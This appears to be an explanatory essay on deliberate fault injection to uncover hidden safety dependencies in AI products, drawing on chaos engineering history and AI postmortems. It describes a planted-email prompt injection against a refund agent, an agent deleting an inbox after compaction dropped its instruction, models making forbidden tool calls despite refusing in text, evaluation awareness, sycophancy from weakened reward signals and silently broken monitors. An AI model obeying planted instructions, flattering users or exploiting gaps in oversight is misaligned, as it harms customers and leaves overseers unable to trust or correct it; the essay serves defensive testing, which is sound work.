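# Deliberate fault injection for finding hidden safety dependencies in deployed AI systems

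## What is removed, and what counts as a hidden safety dependency

Fault injection means deliberately removing, delaying or corrupting part of a system to see how the rest behaves. Engineers began with hardware in the 1970s, shorting connections on circuit boards and watching what failed. Internet companies later developed the practice into chaos engineering, running controlled experiments, often on live services, to find weaknesses before they cause accidents. The method may also suit AI products, whose good behavior can depend on a part that nobody considers a safety feature. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes fault injection as a long-established way to expose hidden failures, but one that is hard to apply to AI agents. Agents tend to fail because their reasoning drifts or they skip a step in a protocol, which is quite different from a hardware fault.

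### The parts of a deployed system

A language model takes in text and produces text, and a product built on one adds other parts around it. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. A model that works through a task by calling tools is an agent. The harness is the software around the model that passes it context, runs its tool calls and applies checks. Many agents, especially those that write code, run in a sandbox, a closed-off space where they can use only certain files, tools and network connections. A safety classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and can block them. A monitor is a program or person that reviews what the system does and raises alerts or pauses it. Any of these parts can be a safeguard, meaning a part that makes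 harmful behavior less likely, less damaging or easier to catch.

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that answers questions, reads the emails on file for an order, and pays refunds through a tool. One line of its system prompt requires the agent to tell the customer the amount of any refund above $200 and where the money will go, then wait for a yes. A safety classifier scores each reply before the customer sees it. A monitor checks completed transactions and alerts staff to unusual ones.

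The fictional shop has an ordinary design. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses refunds as a running example, treats the model, its tools and its instructions as the core of an agent, and advises adding several layers of checks. It also lists large refunds among the few actions that should trigger human oversight until people have some reason to trust the agent.

### A dependency is a difference between two rates

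Whether safe behavior depends on a part is something testers can measure. They run the system on a set of inputs with the part in place, run it again on the same inputs with the part gone, and subtract:

dependency = (rate of harmful behavior with the part removed) − (rate with the part present)

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, such as a line of a prompt, and compare behavior with and without it. The second rate in the formula comes from what chaos engineers call the steady state, the measured normal behavior against which they judge an experiment's effect. Suppose testers replay 200 conversations that each contain a planted false refund instruction. The agent pays out in 2 of them with the confirmation line present and in 50 without it. The dependency on that line is 25% minus 1%, or 24 percentage points.

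Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, made this kind of measurement on seven models. Each test paired a rule with a later request that would break it, and a program checked the agent's resulting tool call. The agents took the forbidden action in 47% of runs when the rule was absent from the conversation and in none when it was present, so the dependency was 47 percentage points. Each model had only 27 runs per condition, so zero violations by one model is still compatible with a true rate of about one in ten, but zero across all seven is much stronger evidence of a low rate. In a more tightly controlled version, Chen gave a single model, GLM-5.1, a summary of the earlier conversation. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted the rule, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary.

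The size of the effect varied a lot with the kind of rule. Chen also tested context compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a short summary that often omits rules. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for general norms, such as not destroying a production database, which models often respect without being told. Violations of one company rule, a $100 spending limit, rose by 43 points. A shop's refund rule looks much more like that spending limit than like a general norm, so a large dependency would not be surprising.

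Some safety wording has very little effect. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports on a model trained to use no more access than its task needs. Deleting the prompt's reminders about this left the trained model's rate of safe success at 97.63%, and lowered the untrained base model's rate only from 61.65% to 60.92%. Cutting the whole prompt to one line lowered the base model's rate to 57.95%, but also removed instructions on how to use the interface. Confusion probably caused some of that drop, though the experiment does not measure how much.

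Testers also have to decide what to count. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models requests for restricted data and found that every one sometimes refused in its text but made the forbidden tool calls anyway. For the refund agent, it is therefore safer to count refunds than to read replies. They also tried adding a layer that blocked forbidden calls, and the models attempted those calls just as often. Removing that layer would let through every call it had been stopping, but testers who counted only attempts would see no change. The shop's monitor raises a similar problem because it acts after the money has left. Switching it off might change how long bad refunds go unnoticed without changing how many there are.

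### What makes a dependency hidden

A system has a hidden safety dependency when its safe behavior relies on a part in a way that no design document records and no test covers. The part was often built for a different purpose.

The shop's confirmation line is an example. The support team wrote it because customers were complaining about refunds that came in the wrong amount or went to an old card. It can also stop a prompt injection attack, which the team never considered. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions in outside content that try to make a model do something its user did not ask for. Suppose a stranger gets an email into the file for an order, and the email contains an instruction to send a $1,000 refund to some other account. The agent reads the email while answering a question about delivery. Without the confirmation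 line, an agent that follows the instruction calls the refund tool and sends the money. With the line, it first has to tell the customer about the refund, and the customer, who never asked for one, says no.

The protection fails if a dishonest customer planted the instruction, because that customer would say yes. The model can also ignore the line, which is only text. A harness can enforce the same rule in code by pausing the refund call until somebody approves it, as OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* assumes that some attacks will work. It compares an agent to a support worker who can grant refunds and will eventually be misled, and it recommends fixed limits outside the worker's control. The shop has no such limit. Its classifier checks only replies, so a polite reply about delivery will pass even if the model has also issued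 an improper refund.

Suppose complaints have been low for a year and a manager deletes the line to speed up service. Complaints stay low, and the tests may well pass too. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents that scores a conversation by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. They point out that an agent could break policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks. When they deleted the entire policy document from the prompt of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, its success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, since most retail rules are close to common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A retail team watching task success might therefore see only a fairly small drop if its whole policy were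 deleted.

The industry does know that confirmations help against prompt injection. *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends them for that purpose. OpenAI (2025), in a safety document for its web-browsing agent Operator, lists user confirmation as a defense against both prompt injection and the model's own mistakes. The shop has no written record of this double role, so the manager who deletes the line has no way to look it up.

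### Five kinds of fault

Removing a component is the simplest fault to inject, but components can also fail in other ways, and a safeguard that handles one kind of failure may not handle another.

A part can be **absent** altogether. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting her inbox. The setup had worked on a small test inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Nobody had removed the instruction on purpose. The safeguard had depended on the size of the inbox, a dependency most people wouldn't think to write down.

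*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident. The agent made no unauthorized deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. By the formula above, the dependency on the repeated instruction is therefore about 17 percentage points rather than 30. In at least one session, the summary had also recast the job as deleting emails, which may explain some of the remaining 13.

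These losses seem to fall mostly on rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. The shop's line is safer than Yue's was because it is in the system prompt, which many harnesses keep intact. Chen found that violations rose by 50 points when a rule was an ordinary user instruction but did not increase when it was in the system prompt.

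A **slow** part works but responds too late. To save time, the software that accompanies OpenAI's guide lets the main agent continue by default while its checks run. If a check finishes after the agent has issued a refund, it is too late to prevent it. If a check never returns a result, the system can either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed), depending on its design. For agents doing security work, OpenAI advises failing closed if a review times out.

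A part can be **wrong**, meaning that it answers on time but incorrectly. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes experiments in which a model stayed fluent after an injected hardware fault but produced a properly formed action that was mistaken, such as an unjustified change to a transaction. At the shop, an order lookup might return the wrong price, and the agent would then refund the wrong sum while following every rule.

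A **stale** answer was once right but is now out of date. For example, the monitor may be comparing refunds with last year's sales, or the agent may be reading a returns policy that the shop has since replaced.

A safeguard can be **silently broken while reporting success**, as when a monitor has crashed but its status page is still green. Configuration can cause the same problem without a crash. In OpenAI's software, checks on incoming messages run only for the first agent in a chain. If a shop splits its system into a reception agent and a refund agent, then attaches such a check to the refund agent, the check appears in the settings but never runs. This kind of failure is probably the worst of the five, because people keep relying on the broken part.

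### How this differs from red teaming and regression tests

Red teaming means attacking a system to see whether it can be made to misbehave. The attackers supply hostile inputs while the system's own parts work as intended. OpenAI had outsiders do this before it released Operator, according to its *Operator System Card* (2025). Fault injection breaks a part of the system instead, and the inputs can be ordinary. A tester may need both. Deleting the shop's confirmation line and replaying a month of requests from honest customers would turn up very little, because the danger only appears when a planted email arrives.

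A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works after it. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, it reran its old confirmation test and reported that the agent asked for confirmation 94% of the time, up from 92%. That test does not measure how many injected instructions would succeed if the agent stopped asking. To find out, testers would have to switch confirmations off and rerun the injection tests.

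Injecting a fault into a live service puts real people at risk. An experiment's blast radius is the users, systems and data it could harm. For an AI agent that issues refunds, this includes all the money the agent could pay out before someone stopped it. In a chaos experiment, engineers measure the system's steady state, predict that it will hold, introduce a fault and look for a difference. Whether the experiment is worth the risk depends on how far its result can be trusted.

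If removing a part greatly changes the system's behavior on well-chosen inputs, that is good evidence of a dependency. A result of no change is harder to interpret. The inputs may not have included the dangerous case. One safeguard may hide the loss of another, so that removing either alone has no visible effect (masking). Or the model may have recognized that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaved better than it would in real use.

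## Planned outages in internet services: what they found and missed

Internet companies have broken their own services on purpose for more than twenty years. Amazon started in the early 2000s, Google in 2006 and Netflix around 2011, as their systems grew too large for anyone to know what relied on what. Their experience helps show whether removing a part can reveal a dependency that nobody wrote down. However, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which published far more anecdotes than counts.

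### The four steps of a chaos experiment

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short public statement of the method last revised in 2019, sets out four steps:

1. Choose a measurable output to represent the system's steady state.
2. Predict that this steady state will continue in both a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a fault of a kind that happens in real life, such as a crashed server or a cut network connection.
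4. Try to disprove the prediction by looking for a difference between the two groups.

For a video service, the steady state might be the number of videos that start playing each second. Engineers could cut some users off from a part of the service they believe is optional, then check whether those users start fewer videos than a matched group. A drop would show that the part was not optional. Finding no drop would give the engineers some confidence that it is, but only for the fault they tried and the output they measured.

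The statement strongly recommends experimenting on live traffic, because systems behave differently depending on their environment and on user activity. Practitioners disagree. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found one author who sees live experiments as the real benefit of the method and others who would rather break a copy of the live system. The review supports live experiments, provided that engineers can control the fault.

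The earliest programs, at Amazon and Google, did not follow all four steps. They took down whole services or data centers without a control group, which they hardly needed because the effects were so large. Control groups became important when Netflix began to look for smaller effects.

### Google's outages of a service that seldom failed

Chubby is a Google service that helps programs spread across many machines agree on which of them is in charge, and stores small files they all need. It is the closest precedent for a hidden safety dependency, because it was so reliable that teams built services that depended on it never failing.

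*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006) reports 61 outages at Google across a sample of installations that together ran for 700 days. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most applications much. The other nine amount to about one per installation every 78 days. Developers tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team built a system of hundreds of machines that began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new master server, a switch that took 14 seconds in a typical installation.

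Google's developers also found new uses for Chubby. Its designers meant it to coordinate programs, but its most popular use became looking up the network addresses of other programs. The shop's confirmation line gained a second role in much the same way.

Google first tried less disruptive remedies. It reviewed teams' plans for using Chubby, gave them software that shielded applications from Chubby outages, and studied each real outage for ways to make applications less sensitive to the next one. The reviews were limited because developers often could not predict how people would later use their services.

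These remedies were apparently not enough. The global installation of Chubby, which kept copies in widely separated parts of the world, failed so rarely that teams went on adding dependencies to it. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways users could see. Google therefore began taking Chubby down on purpose, as described in *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its book on running reliable services. Each quarter, if real failures have not pushed Chubby's availability below its target, engineers cause an outage.

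If Chubby's availability target were 99.99%, it could be down for about 13 of the 129,600 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If real failures had used up 3 of those minutes, engineers could take it down for about 10 more. A team that had recently come to rely on Chubby would discover the dependency within a few months, probably before other teams had built much on top of its work.

Google later did the same with a set of servers that let staff reach internal services from outside the company for testing. According to *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017), these servers could be down for 48 hours before the support team had to think about fixing them. Experimental services used them anyway, and some of those services became critical. A few hours of unplanned downtime then caused what Ross and Rensin call "widespread consternation". The servers' owners now send out a warning each quarter,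 then spend several hours blocking all traffic except from a short list of exempt services. They can quickly lift the block if a major problem appears. At the end they have a list of the services that should not have been using the servers, and they help move each one somewhere more suitable.

Google does not say how many dependencies either exercise found, but it judged both worth repeating every quarter, which is some evidence that they kept finding more. A list of named services is also more useful than a general finding that the system is fragile, because someone can then fix each one.

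### GameDay and DiRT

Amazon worked on a larger scale. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed exercises called GameDay in which the company lost something as big as a data center. He told staff a few months ahead that an exercise was coming, but not exactly when or in which building. Teams used the time to look for single points of failure, so some of the benefit came before anything broke. Robbins's team then cut the power to a real facility and let the systems fail. Some exercises also knocked out the monitoring tools staff needed to see what was happening, or the management systems they needed for recovery.

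Google runs a comparable program called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), which its site reliability engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside the program, reports that the first major outage took down the main servers that store Google's source code and exposed several critical functions that depended on those servers and had no backup copy.

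A later exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View by taking down a data center in the area. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, but this failed because the organizers had also disconnected the headquarters. The outage also broke the authentication systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but redirecting them required a system that the outage had affected. The engineers couldn't work, so they all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

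The exercises tested written procedures too. In Google's first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, and the organizers learned that the line held only 40 callers. During a simulated power cut, a data center needed diesel fuel. Nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending process, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

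Other drills revealed unexpected dependencies. Engineers took down a network in São Paulo, and this broke connections in Mexico. Another time they shut down a facility that turned out to house the system for paging staff about emergencies. A single companywide exercise could uncover about a thousand issues across hundreds of services, but these ranged from missing documentation to serious failures, and not all of them were hidden dependencies.

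DiRT occupied hundreds of staff for several days and caused accidental outages, some of which lost revenue. To limit the damage, Google lets owners exempt a service from a test they already know it would fail. They must record the exemption as a failure, and they cannot claim a pass without running the test. The same rule would suit a team that already knows its agent is unsafe without a certain safeguard, because once the team has written the dependency down, it has much less reason to demonstrate it on real customers.

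### Netflix and the matched control group

Netflix began with a program called Chaos Monkey, which picked servers at random during working hours and shut them down. This encouraged engineers to build services that could lose any one server without users noticing. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) reports that Netflix ran Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays and simulated the loss of an entire region of data centers once a month in an exercise called Chaos Kong. The company repeated the tests because its software, settings and video catalog kept changing, which made old results less trustworthy.

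A dead server is fairly easy to handle because another can replace it. A service that responds slowly or returns errors can cause subtler problems. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform Netflix built to study such faults. Its main example is the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, people should still be able to watch videos, though they may have to find their place again.

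To test this, the platform picks 1% of users at random for the treatment group and another 1% for the control group. It then makes two small copies of the service that calls bookmarks. If the original runs on 180 servers, each copy gets two. Requests from the treatment group go to one copy and carry a tag that makes every call to bookmarks fail. Requests from the control group go to the other copy, where calls to bookmarks work normally. Because both groups use a small, freshly started copy, any problem with the copies themselves should affect both groups equally. The main measure is how many videos each group manages to start.

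The platform counts successful and failed starts every second and ends an experiment early if the harm looks excessive. Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, when engineers are around to respond. Together, concurrent experiments can affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.

The experiments found several timeouts that engineers had set wrongly. They also showed that some services were more critical to the business than their owners had intended, which is close to the definition of a hidden dependency. In one case, the platform added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. The calling service had a limited number of workers, and its timeout was so long that all of them were left waiting. The service then stopped making the call for a while and gave everyone a fallback, a default answer meant for emergencies. Engineers fixed the problem by shortening the timeout. Making the call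 fail might not have revealed the problem, because a call that fails at once doesn't keep a worker waiting.

Basiri and colleagues also acknowledge a failure that the method missed. In one experiment, they made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. In a later incident, the same service disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find it. The experiment had not tested this failure because the tool could inject only one type of error at each point.

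Failures that affected only small groups of users were also hard to detect. If only a tiny fraction of customers own a certain brand of television, all of them could lose video without visibly changing the total number of video starts. Netflix could have put more of those customers into experiments, but was reluctant to expose them to more risk. Error counts are more sensitive to failures in small groups, but they are very noisy because one faulty device that keeps retrying can produce many errors. The team had to substantially raise the error threshold for automatically stopping an experiment.

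The software that chose experiments automatically also skipped any it classified as unsafe, such as removing a service that had no fallback. This protected customers but concentrated the automatic tests on services that already looked safe to lose. The surprising results were therefore cases where a seemingly optional service turned out to matter.

### Working backward from a success

Choosing what to remove is difficult when several parts can fail together. A system with *n* parts, each either working or absent, has 2ⁿ possible combinations. With 100 parts that is about 10³⁰, too many to test. Random choice is unlikely to find the rare combinations that matter, and relying on experts' hunches takes a lot of their time.

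Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, adapted a method called lineage-driven fault injection for Netflix. The method starts with a request that succeeded and works out which removals could have prevented the success. In a simplified example, a user asks for a list of videos. A gateway receives the request and gets the list from a cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache is unavailable, the gateway can use a database instead. The search then runs as follows:

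1. Trace the successful request. It used the gateway and the cache.
2. List every known way to succeed. Here these are {gateway, cache} and {gateway, database}.
3. Compute the smallest sets of removals that would break every way on the list. These are {gateway} and {cache, database}.
4. Inject one of those sets. If the request fails, the engineers have found a combination that the system cannot survive.
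5. If the request succeeds, find out how. Perhaps the gateway returned a standard list of popular videos. Add {gateway, standard list} to the known ways, compute the sets again and continue until there are none left to test.

Let W₁, …, Wₖ be the known sets of parts that are each enough for success. A set of removals F is worth testing only if it includes at least one part from every Wᵢ. Removing the cache alone fails this condition because the database is still there, so engineers can skip that test. The database masks the loss of the cache, and only removing both would reveal that the user needed one of them.

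The original method needed programs written in a special research language, which Netflix could not adopt, so the team used existing traces of which services took part in each request. A trace shows only the path a request took, so they had to add the alternative paths to their model separately. The method also required repeating a request with different parts removed, but Netflix's services changed constantly and a repeated request could itself alter stored data. Alvaro and colleagues therefore treated requests from different users as repeats if they involved the same set of services.

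*Monkeys in lab coats*, a talk by Alvaro and Andrus about the project, gives results for the requests that start the Netflix app. These involved about 100 services, so there were about 10³⁰ possible combinations of failures. The team ran 200 experiments and found 6 critical bugs. That is a good result, although the talk does not compare it with 200 experiments chosen at random or by experts. It also depends on how complete the model was, because the calculation can only use known ways for a request to succeed.

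Measuring success was also difficult. Services sometimes returned "200 OK", the standard code for success, for requests that had produced an error on the customer's screen. The team switched to reports from customers' own devices and counted a bug only when more than 75% of the affected requests failed. Some experiments then produced no reports at all, because the injected fault had broken the reporting as well as the request. The team therefore treated missing reports as failures until somebody had investigated.

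### Two outages that earlier tests did not prevent

Facebook had been running large drills for years when it disappeared from the internet on October 4, 2021, for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on the backbone, the private network connecting the company's data centers. An engineer ran a command meant to measure spare capacity, and it disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had a tool that checked commands for such mistakes, but a bug that nobody knew about until the outage stopped it from blocking this one.

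A second safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers that translate web names into numerical addresses. If one of these sites cannot reach the data centers, it stops advertising its servers to the rest of the internet. This makes sense when the fault is in that site's own connection. This time every site lost contact with the data centers, so they all stopped advertising their servers, which became unreachable even though they still worked.

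Engineers could not reach the data centers remotely, and many of their internal repair tools depended on the same name servers. They had to go in person, and the buildings' physical security slowed them down. Drills at Amazon and Google had already disabled the tools that people needed for recovery. Facebook's own drills had taken a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but never the backbone.

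The drills still helped once the backbone was working again. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook credits the drills with teaching staff to restore services gradually, and there were no further systemwide failures. The drills had tested only the failures that someone had thought to try, but they gave staff practice at recovery that was useful in an unrehearsed outage.

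The Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025 began when engineers turned off an internal tool for testing firewall rules. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and checks it for attacks. To protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, the engineers were increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, and the testing tool could not handle the larger size. They turned it off because the tool itself did not affect customer traffic and nobody needed it at the time (Cloudflare, 2025).

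Cloudflare staff disabled a rule with a killswitch, a control for quickly turning off a faulty rule. They followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule that works by running another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the inner rules, but later code still expected their results and crashed when it found none. The bug had been there for many years. Customers who used the standard firewall rules on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw errors on nearly every request. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. A newer version did not have the bug.

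The engineers were probably right that customers did not depend on the testing tool, but removing it caused the failure by sending the system into code that had never run in that situation. A gradual rollout might well have caught this on a few machines, but the killswitch used a configuration system that sent changes to every server within seconds. Cloudflare had suffered a similar outage on November 18 and was still working on a fix. Cloudflare's *Code orange fail small complete* reports that most internal configuration changes now roll out in stages while software watches for problems.

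### What carries over to AI products

The shop from the previous section could copy much of this. It could compare two agents that differ only in whether they have the confirmation line, as Netflix did with its two copies of a service, and repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model. It could also trace why a planted instruction failed to produce a refund. The customer may have refused, or the model may have ignored the instruction by itself. Removing the confirmation line can only make a difference in cases where the model would have obeyed the instruction.

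The way internet companies detect failures is much harder to copy. When Chubby goes down, the programs that need it start failing, and their owners soon find out. Cloudflare's automated alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the faulty change. But if the shop loses its confirmation line, its service metrics may even improve slightly, because the agent asks one fewer question.

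Random samples of live traffic are also less informative when the danger is rare. Nearly every Netflix user tries to start a video, so even 1% of users provides plenty of evidence. If the shop handles 50,000 conversations a month and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, a 1% treatment group would have 500 conversations and only about a 5% chance of including an attack. If the agent obeyed a quarter of such instructions, the chance of seeing even one bad refund would be about 1%, so the experiment would almost certainly find no difference. Testers would need to supply the attacks themselves, preferably in a setting where the agent can't pay out real money.

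An automatic stop would not help much either, because the shop may not learn that a refund was improper until a customer complains or somebody checks the accounts, and by then the money may be gone. Netflix, by contrast, can tell within seconds that videos are failing to start, and most viewers can try again later.

A planned outage like Chubby's could still show which products depend on a shared safety classifier, provided each product fails closed. If a company took the classifier down for an hour, the products that use it would stop. The outage would not show how much harm the classifier normally prevents, because those products would send no replies. To measure that, testers have to let the products run without the classifier, but the products would then keep working with no visible sign of trouble.

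Cloudflare faces a similar choice in its own repairs. After the December outage, it said that its systems would respond to a corrupt configuration file by returning to a known good state or letting traffic through without scoring it. This should prevent many outages. But if the December bug had let requests through unchecked instead of returning errors, the chart of error rates would probably have stayed flat. Some Cloudflare customers had to consider the risk of unchecked traffic after the November outage. Krebs on Security (2025) passed on advice that they find out which protections had been off or bypassed, for how long, and what traffic had reached them in the meantime. A shop that had lost its confirmation line would similarly have to search through refunds that its own records listed as successful.

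## Postmortems of AI products changed by a prompt line or a training signal

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published postmortems, accounts of what went wrong and why, after a change made one of their AI products worse. None of them had set out to run an experiment, but each had to work out which change was to blame, and a tester who removes a part on purpose has to answer much the same question.

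### Grok: old instructions return for 16 hours

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can call on it by tagging it in a post. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that handles requests before they reach the model and accidentally added instructions it had already retired. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in some cases it did so unprompted.

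xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update. The company's full statement, which a page called *groks instructies* reproduces, lists eleven added instructions. Some look harmless, such as an instruction to reply in the language of the post. To find the harmful ones, engineers ran ablations and other experiments, and they ended up blaming three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

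According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its "core values". It was supposed to respond responsibly and refuse unsavory requests, but it prioritized engaging the user and fitting in with the thread, so its reply could be hateful if earlier posts were. Two of the three lines are about style, so a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions could easily have approved them.

The model had not changed. xAI normally tests a new model by itself, then again with Grok's system prompt and tools. It did not explain in its statement how the update got past these checks. Perhaps the tests covered the prompt xAI meant to use, not the text the model received.

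After deleting the added instructions, engineers simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, so the check was sure to include the dangerous cases, and confirmed that the problem was gone. However, xAI did not report how often Grok misbehaved with each line present, or whether any of the three lines would have caused trouble alone.

### Claude Code: three changes that overlapped

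Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. Its case concerns the quality of the agent's work, not safety, but Anthropic described in some detail how it traced a fault to one line of a prompt. Users began to complain in early March 2026 that the agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
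|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how much the model reasons, to reduce delays | March 4 to April 7 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful |
| A length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

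Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

The length limit restricted the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ablated individual lines of the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the line.

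The earlier tests missed the drop because none of them was sensitive to it. When a team runs many evaluations, one may well show a small drop by chance, but chance is less likely here because both models had the same drop. Anthropic also says the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have a smaller effect in a different prompt.

The bug that cleared old reasoning was harder to find. The agent normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made earlier edits. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug kept deleting all but the latest piece of reasoning. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and staff had used it daily without catching the bug.

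Two unrelated experiments then made the bug difficult to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A planned removal could likewise fail to reveal a problem if the testers' copy of a product differs slightly from the one customers use. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

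### GPT-4o: a check that existed only in training

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

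The cause was how OpenAI had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

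A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three new changes each favor the flattering answer by 0.4 points. The honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher with any one change and 0.2 points higher with any two, but with all three it scores 0.2 points lower, and training starts to reward flattery. A team that tests the changes one at a time will approve all of them.

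Removing parts of the running product could not have revealed this dependency, because the reward signal scored answers only during training. By release, all that remained was its effect on the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. A tester could have switched off the system prompt, the memory feature and every safety classifier without changing those weights. Switching off memory might have taught them something, since OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. But to measure how much the model's honesty depended on the primary signal, OpenAI would have had to train one version with the signal at full strength and another with it weakened, then compare how often each flattered users. Testing every combination of three training changes would take eight versions.

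OpenAI would also have needed a test for sycophancy, which its release process did not include. Its standard evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test comparing users of the new version with users of the old one. Like Netflix's experiments, the A/B test had a control group, but it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

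In a less serious case, OpenAI traced a behavior back to training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The habit was strongest in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026 and the mentions fell, but they rose again with GPT-5.5, which had never offered it. Finding the cause required records from training. By then, OpenAI had compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favor the answers with creatures. The habit had spread to ordinary answers, probably helped by OpenAI's reuse of the model's own outputs as training data.

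### How to test a prompt line by line

Prompts are much easier to take apart than training. The online shop could examine its refund agent's prompt as follows:

1. Split the prompt into clauses that each do one thing. The confirmation line has three: state the amount, say where the money will go, and wait for a yes.
2. Run the full prompt several times on a broad set of evaluations, to measure the steady state and how much the scores vary by chance.
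3. Delete one clause, or replace it with neutral text of the same length.
4. Rerun the whole set, including tests for harms that nobody associates with that clause.
5. Put the clause back and repeat with the next one.
6. Do all of this again for each model the product uses.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example with a math puzzle whose prompt has three parts. The researchers removed one part at a time and sampled five answers for each removal. Removing the figures needed for the calculation changed one answer, removing an instruction to convert the units changed all five, and removing an instruction to report a number smaller than the true result changed none.

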